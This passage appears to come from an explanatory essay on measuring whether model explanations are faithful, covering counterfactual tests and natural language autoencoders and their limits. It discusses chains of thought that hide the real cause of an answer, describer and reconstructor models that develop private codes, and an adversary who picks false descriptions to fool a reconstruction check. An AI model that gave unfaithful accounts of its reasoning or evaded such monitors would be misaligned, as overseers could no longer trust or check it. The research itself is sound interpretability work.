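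If the answer stays the same however the chain is damaged, the model probably didn't need the chain. This is a fair reason to deny that the chain is causally faithful. The chain could still be an accurate description, because the model may have carried out the same steps internally before writing them down. Similarly, a student who already knows that 7 × 8 = 56 can still correctly describe how they calculated it earlier.

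### Dependence and accuracy

Bentham and colleagues (2024) raised a further problem for tests that compare a model's answers with and without its chain of thought. In the original test, an unchanged answer counted as a sign of unfaithfulness. They adjusted the test for models' preference for certain answer positions and found that the adjusted measure correlated strongly with accuracy.

High accuracy both with and without a chain of thought limits how often the chain can change a model's answer. If a model is right 95% of the time under each condition, both answers must be right on at least 90% of the questions. The chain can then change the answer on at most 10% of them, however faithful the model's explanations are. A model that is right half the time under each condition could change its answer on every question. Comparing how often the chain changes each model's answers would therefore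 partly measure how easy the questions are for each model.

The best reply is to compare chains for questions of similar difficulty, or to use a finer measure than whether the answer changed. NLDD is such a measure, and Gemma's negative score alongside 99% accuracy shows that a model can be accurate even when its answers don't depend on its chain. But NLDD still can't distinguish a model that ignores its chain from one that reads the chain and checks it against the question, because both may keep the right answer when a step is wrong.

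### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank's objection, that comparing a model's outputs shows only self-consistency, applies to all of these measures, including the counterfactual test. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests whether the factors that models cite are necessary or sufficient for their answers. It acknowledges a similar limit, that its scores measure "observable dependence" under particular changes to the input but don't recover the internal computation.

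Parcalabescu and Frank do not claim that their own measure, CC-SHAP, measures faithfulness, but it makes a more detailed comparison. It calculates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and how much to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If the note contributed heavily to B and hardly at all to the explanation, the patterns would differ. They ran CC-SHAP and existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks.

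CC-SHAP doesn't need anyone to suspect the note in advance, which is an advantage over the counterfactual test. However, Nguyen and colleagues object that tests of this kind never assess what the explanation says. The note could have steered the model towards a defense of B, making every sentence of the textbook argument more probable. It would then contribute heavily to both the answer and the explanation, so the patterns would match even though the explanation doesn't mention the note.

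The strength of the self-consistency objection depends on what a reader wants from an explanation. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing the input shifts the output, the output really does depend on what was changed. That is enough for a reader who wants to know whether the note mattered, but not for one who wants to know whether the model added two numbers by carrying a 1, because many internal procedures give the same answers to the same inputs.

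Even the claim about the note needs controls. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and that deleting a comma can unexpectedly change its output. A researcher should therefore measure how much trivial edits move the probabilities before attributing a shift to the note. A shift of 0.70 would exceed most such noise, but the shifts of 0.05 in the example might not.

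Examining the model's internal activity would be the natural way to meet the objection, but the results can be hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Gemma's internal activity during a bracket-matching task. The classifiers identified the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, while the model answered none of the problems correctly. The information was present in the model but evidently didn't lead to correct answers. To show that an explanation describes the process behind an answer, a researcher would have to change the relevant internal activity and check that the answer changes as the explanation implies.

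## What happens when explanations are trained or selected to be probable

Low perplexity might be weak evidence of faithfulness among the explanations a model ordinarily writes, but it might stop being evidence once someone uses it to choose or train explanations. Choosing the explanations with the lowest perplexity favors extreme cases, which may not follow the general trend. Training also changes which explanations the model writes.

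### Picking the most probable of several explanations

Suppose that a model answers B because of the note, and that its explanations occur in the following proportions (the numbers are invented).

| Explanation | Perplexity | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the note | 2.0 | 30% |
| Cites the note | 3.0 | 20% |
| The textbook argument in its stock wording | 1.5 | 10% |
| Another argument from the question | 2.0 | 15% |
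| Another argument from the question | 3.0 | 25% |

A perplexity of 2.0 or lower is found in 60% of the faithful explanations and 50% of the unfaithful ones. These rates are the same as in the earlier examples, so a perplexity in this range is weak evidence that a single randomly sampled explanation is faithful.

Now suppose that the researcher samples ten explanations and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity, breaking ties at random. The stock argument wins whenever it appears, and the chance that it appears at least once is

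$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

The explanation the researcher keeps is faithful only about 23% of the time, even though half of all samples are faithful. With 30 samples, the kept explanation is faithful about 3% of the time.

The two results are compatible because they depend on different parts of the perplexity range. The comparison of 60% with 50% covers every explanation with a perplexity of 2.0 or lower. Picking the explanation with the minimum perplexity depends mostly on the very lowest values, which only the stock argument reaches in this example. A study of ordinary samples could easily miss the problem, since the stock argument makes up only a tenth of them.

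Training a model to write probable explanations can have a larger effect than selecting them, because training makes some explanations more common and can produce new ones. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, typically leads to degenerate text when the only reward is the text's probability. If the model being trained also scores the explanations, its perplexities may fall for faithful and unfaithful explanations alike, leaving little difference to measure.

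### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers therefore usually combine probability with another goal. One example is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA explains an activation, the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one layer and one token. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study:

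- The describer turns the activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes four or five short passages about it.
- The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It has only the layers of the original model up to the one where the activation came from, plus a final step that converts its internal state into a prediction.

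If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ the reconstruction, the describer's reward is

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

The reward is highest when the reconstruction matches the original activation. During training, the describer generates several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes those with higher rewards more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the same descriptions. This training doesn't require labels marking descriptions as right or wrong, which helps because nobody knows the full content of an activation.

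Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report overall quality as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always predicted the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### The warm start and the Kullback–Leibler penalty

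The reward doesn't require the description to be readable, so the two models could develop a code of their own. In some early experiments, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take two steps to prevent this.

The first is a warm start before reinforcement learning, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and summarizes the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The describer learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude Opus 4.5 never sees the activations, so its summaries are informed guesses about what the activations contain.

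The second measure is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the formula

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical. If $P$ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $Q$ gives each 0.5, it is about 0.37. In an NLA, $P$ is the describer's current distribution over descriptions, $\pi(z \mid h)$, and $Q$ is its distribution after the warm start, $\pi_0(z \mid h)$. Apart from some rescaling of the reward, training tries to maximize

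$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[r(h, z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty favors descriptions that were probable after the warm start, but it doesn't simply minimize perplexity. It can be split into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[-\log \pi_0(z \mid h)\big] - H(\pi)$$

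The first part is the average negative log-probability of the descriptions under the warm-started describer, from which perplexity is computed. The second part, the entropy $H(\pi)$, lowers the penalty when the describer spreads its probability over many descriptions. This discourages the describer from always writing the most probable description, as it would if low perplexity were the only goal.

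### Two probabilities, neither of which measures truth

*Lecture 10*, published on the textbook's website, describes training with this kind of penalty as moving a model towards a "reward-tilted reference". For an NLA with a fixed reconstructor, the ideal describer would be

$$\pi^*(z \mid h) \propto \pi_0(z \mid h)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(h, z)}{\beta}\right)$$

The first factor, which comes from the penalty, is the probability that the warm-started describer would write this description for this activation. The second, which comes from the reconstruction reward, depends on how well the description identifies the activation. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for activations scaled to length 1, this reward amounts to the log-probability of the activation given the description, under a simple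 model and up to constants. Reconstruction resembles answer support in this respect, with an activation in place of the answer.

For example, suppose the warm-started describer is ten times as likely to write "an exam question about chemistry" as "an exam question with a note giving the answer B", and the squared reconstruction errors are 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. A penalty strength of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the second description by $e^{4} \approx 55$, which makes it about five times as likely as the first. With a strength of 0.2, the factor is only 2.7, and the first remains almost four times as likely as the second.

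Neither factor measures whether a description is true. A false description, such as "An exam question with a note giving the answer C", might be just as probable as a true one and lead to almost the same reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain many false statements. For instance, when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was given text about Korean historical records, its description named a source that the text didn't mention. The NLA's broad claims about a text's subject were more accurate than its specific ones.

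Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted single claims and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, so reconstruction gives some information about truth. But individual results were noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

### Whether reconstruction can detect one false claim

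Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well a reconstructor can distinguish two accounts of the same activation, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B and activations from 40 conversations. For each activation, the reconstructor converted several candidate descriptions into activations, and Denamganaï selected the candidate whose reconstruction was closest in direction to the original activation.

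When the alternatives were descriptions of other activations, the NLA's own description won all 320 comparisons. In the harder version, another language model changed a claim in the description and almost nothing else. In one case, it replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in a statement about the user's legal problem. The original description won only 60.2% of these comparisons, with a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, which is compatible with guessing. This result comes from 35 conversations, because Denamganaï kept only alterations that a separate judge confirmed had changed the meaning.

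The angles between activations help explain the result. The reconstructed activation was typically about 22 degrees from the true one. Making one claim in the description false increased this error by 0.06 degrees on average. Lightly paraphrasing the description while keeping every claim true increased it more, by 1.78 degrees, and substituting another activation's description increased it by about 24 degrees.

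However, Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true, and checks only that the altered content doesn't appear in the conversation. If the describer made up the original claim, both versions are false, and even a perfect reconstructor might not favor the original. This could be common. In Lek and colleagues' study, an automated judge found that 92.6% of the claims from a released NLA for the same model were unsupported by the conversation or passage. The 60.2% may therefore underestimate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

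Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested more claims with a similar method. He changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative and counted the claim as grounded if the reconstruction score fell by more than 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded. This is a lower bound because the method misses some real dependence. In a separate control, reconstruction detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed real dependence at the same rate, the true figure would still be only about 7.5%.

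Much of the missing detail may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained simple classifiers on the activations, and they were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. If so, a describer that has learned to write specific-sounding passages would have to invent the specifics, and reconstruction would do little to penalize them.

### Private codes and edited descriptions

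A false claim can also improve the reconstruction if the describer and reconstructor have learned to use it as a private code. Dingeto found such codes in small models that he trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content was known exactly. They appeared in all five standard training runs. To confirm that the codes were private, he replaced the reconstructor with one that hadn't been trained on the describer's outputs. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

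The released NLAs show little sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. In Denamganaï's experiment, a typical paraphrase by another model moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different activation did. The warm start and the penalty probably help keep the descriptions in ordinary language, but those descriptions can still be false.

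Dingeto also tested what happens when someone selects false descriptions for their reconstruction scores. An adversary replaced a true word in a description with whichever false word gave the highest score. This removed about 87% of the penalty that the false word would otherwise have received. Picking the explanation with the lowest perplexity has the same problem, because a score that distinguishes true from false statements on average does so much less well among statements chosen for their scores.

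Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study so that simple classifiers can read selected facts from its activations. When he applied it to Pythia 160M, a small language model, the share of words that the describer correctly reported as present in the text rose from 6% to 44%. A new classifier also ranked true statements above the adversary's false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% without RECAP. However, the method covers only facts that developers select in advance, and it shows only that the model stores those facts, not that the model uses them. When Dingeto altered the relevant activations, the model's behavior barely changed.

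### Flow-NLA and the activation's likelihood

The rate of false claims may also rise during training. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus v1.5 8B with the standard method. A judge model split each description into separate claims and checked whether the source text supported them. Another judge counted writing defects, such as unfinished sentences and contradictions.

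An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations come from successive points in training runs, where any two quantities that both rose would correlate, so they don't show that better reconstruction caused the increase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, using Claude models and different judges, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, although writing quality declined. An unsupported claim may also be correct about the activation, which might represent a prediction of text that hasn't appeared yet.

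Lek and colleagues argue that the standard reward overlooks some useful information. Suppose that an activation could be one of four arrows of length 1, pointing up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right still average to zero. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest expected squared error for a prediction of length 1 is

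$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

This is 2 with or without the word "horizontal", so the describer earns nothing for a true and informative statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, replaces the single prediction with a test of noise removal. The reconstructor receives a mixture of the activation and random noise,

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the proportions. Using the description, it has to work out which part is noise. If the noisy arrow lies between right and up, "horizontal" now helps, because it rules out up. The describer's reward combines the errors over many noise levels and gives a lower bound on $\log p(h \mid z)$, the log-likelihood of the activation given the description, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the description. In the example of the arrows, "horizontal" doubles the probability of the true direction and adds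 about $\log 2$ to the reward.

The next table compares Flow-NLA with NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained on the standard reward. Accuracy is how often a judge, seeing only the description, correctly answered questions about the source text.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
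| Qwen | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA preserved accuracy and reduced unsupported claims by 8.5 to 17 points, but for every model, more than 60% of the claims still had no support in the source text. It is unclear why the method makes explanations more truthful, because its reward still favors any text that predicts the activation, including false text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this and say other differences between the training runs may have contributed to the improvement.

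The improvement doesn't support the likelihood assumption, because Flow-NLA raises the likelihood of the activation given the description, whereas perplexity measures the likelihood of the description itself.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

A description may make only true claims about the text and still fail to explain what the model does. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to recover an activation. A library shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents.

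NLAs differ from experiments that change a model's internal state and check the effect on its output. In one such experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found a feature that seemed to represent Texas, and when they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The explanation could have failed this test, because the model's answer didn't depend on what the researchers believed about the feature. In an NLA, by contrast, the reconstructor that scores a description has been trained together with the describer that wrote it.

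The objection is a sound criticism of reconstruction, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran experiments that change the model's internal state. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyme, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed this and related words to fit "mouse", reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, the prompt rewarded even numbers, and changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made the model choose odd numbers more often.

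Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the second result as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may simply have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. Their reading seems fair, because the experiments show that vectors built from descriptions can influence the model predictably but don't establish that the original description correctly identified a belief.

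### Usefulness in audits

An NLA can be useful without meeting this standard if researchers treat its descriptions as leads to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, which suggested the model had inferred that the user was a foreign speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. Their conclusion rests on those examples, so it would stand even if many details in the descriptions were wrong.

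Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens, and these claims were more often true. Checking for recurrence resembles counting how often a model gives the same reason in different words. The check may work partly because training doesn't directly reward recurrence. If it did, the describer might learn to repeat false claims too.

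Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this usefulness on tasks that resemble audits. In one set of tasks, Qwen3 8B had to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had but didn't report when asked directly.

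Across 12 training runs, every measure of usefulness improved during the first 100 steps. But by step 500, the descriptions had become worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind answers to maths problems, even though the reconstruction reward kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the describer may drop information useful to an auditor in favor of details that help reconstruction more.

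They also tried rewarding claims that a judge model rated true and penalizing those it rated false. Using this reward for the last fifty steps of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Using it throughout training made them vague and hedged, probably because a vague claim is rarely false.

The task closest to the exam note example gave less encouraging results. Qwen3 8B saw 30 questions with a black square beside the right option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge read the NLA's description and had to decide whether the square had caused the mistake. Performance didn't improve after the first 100 steps, and changing the NLA's design didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing think activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. In that case, an NLA could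 correctly report that the model had noticed the note, but its description might not reveal whether the model would have answered D without it.
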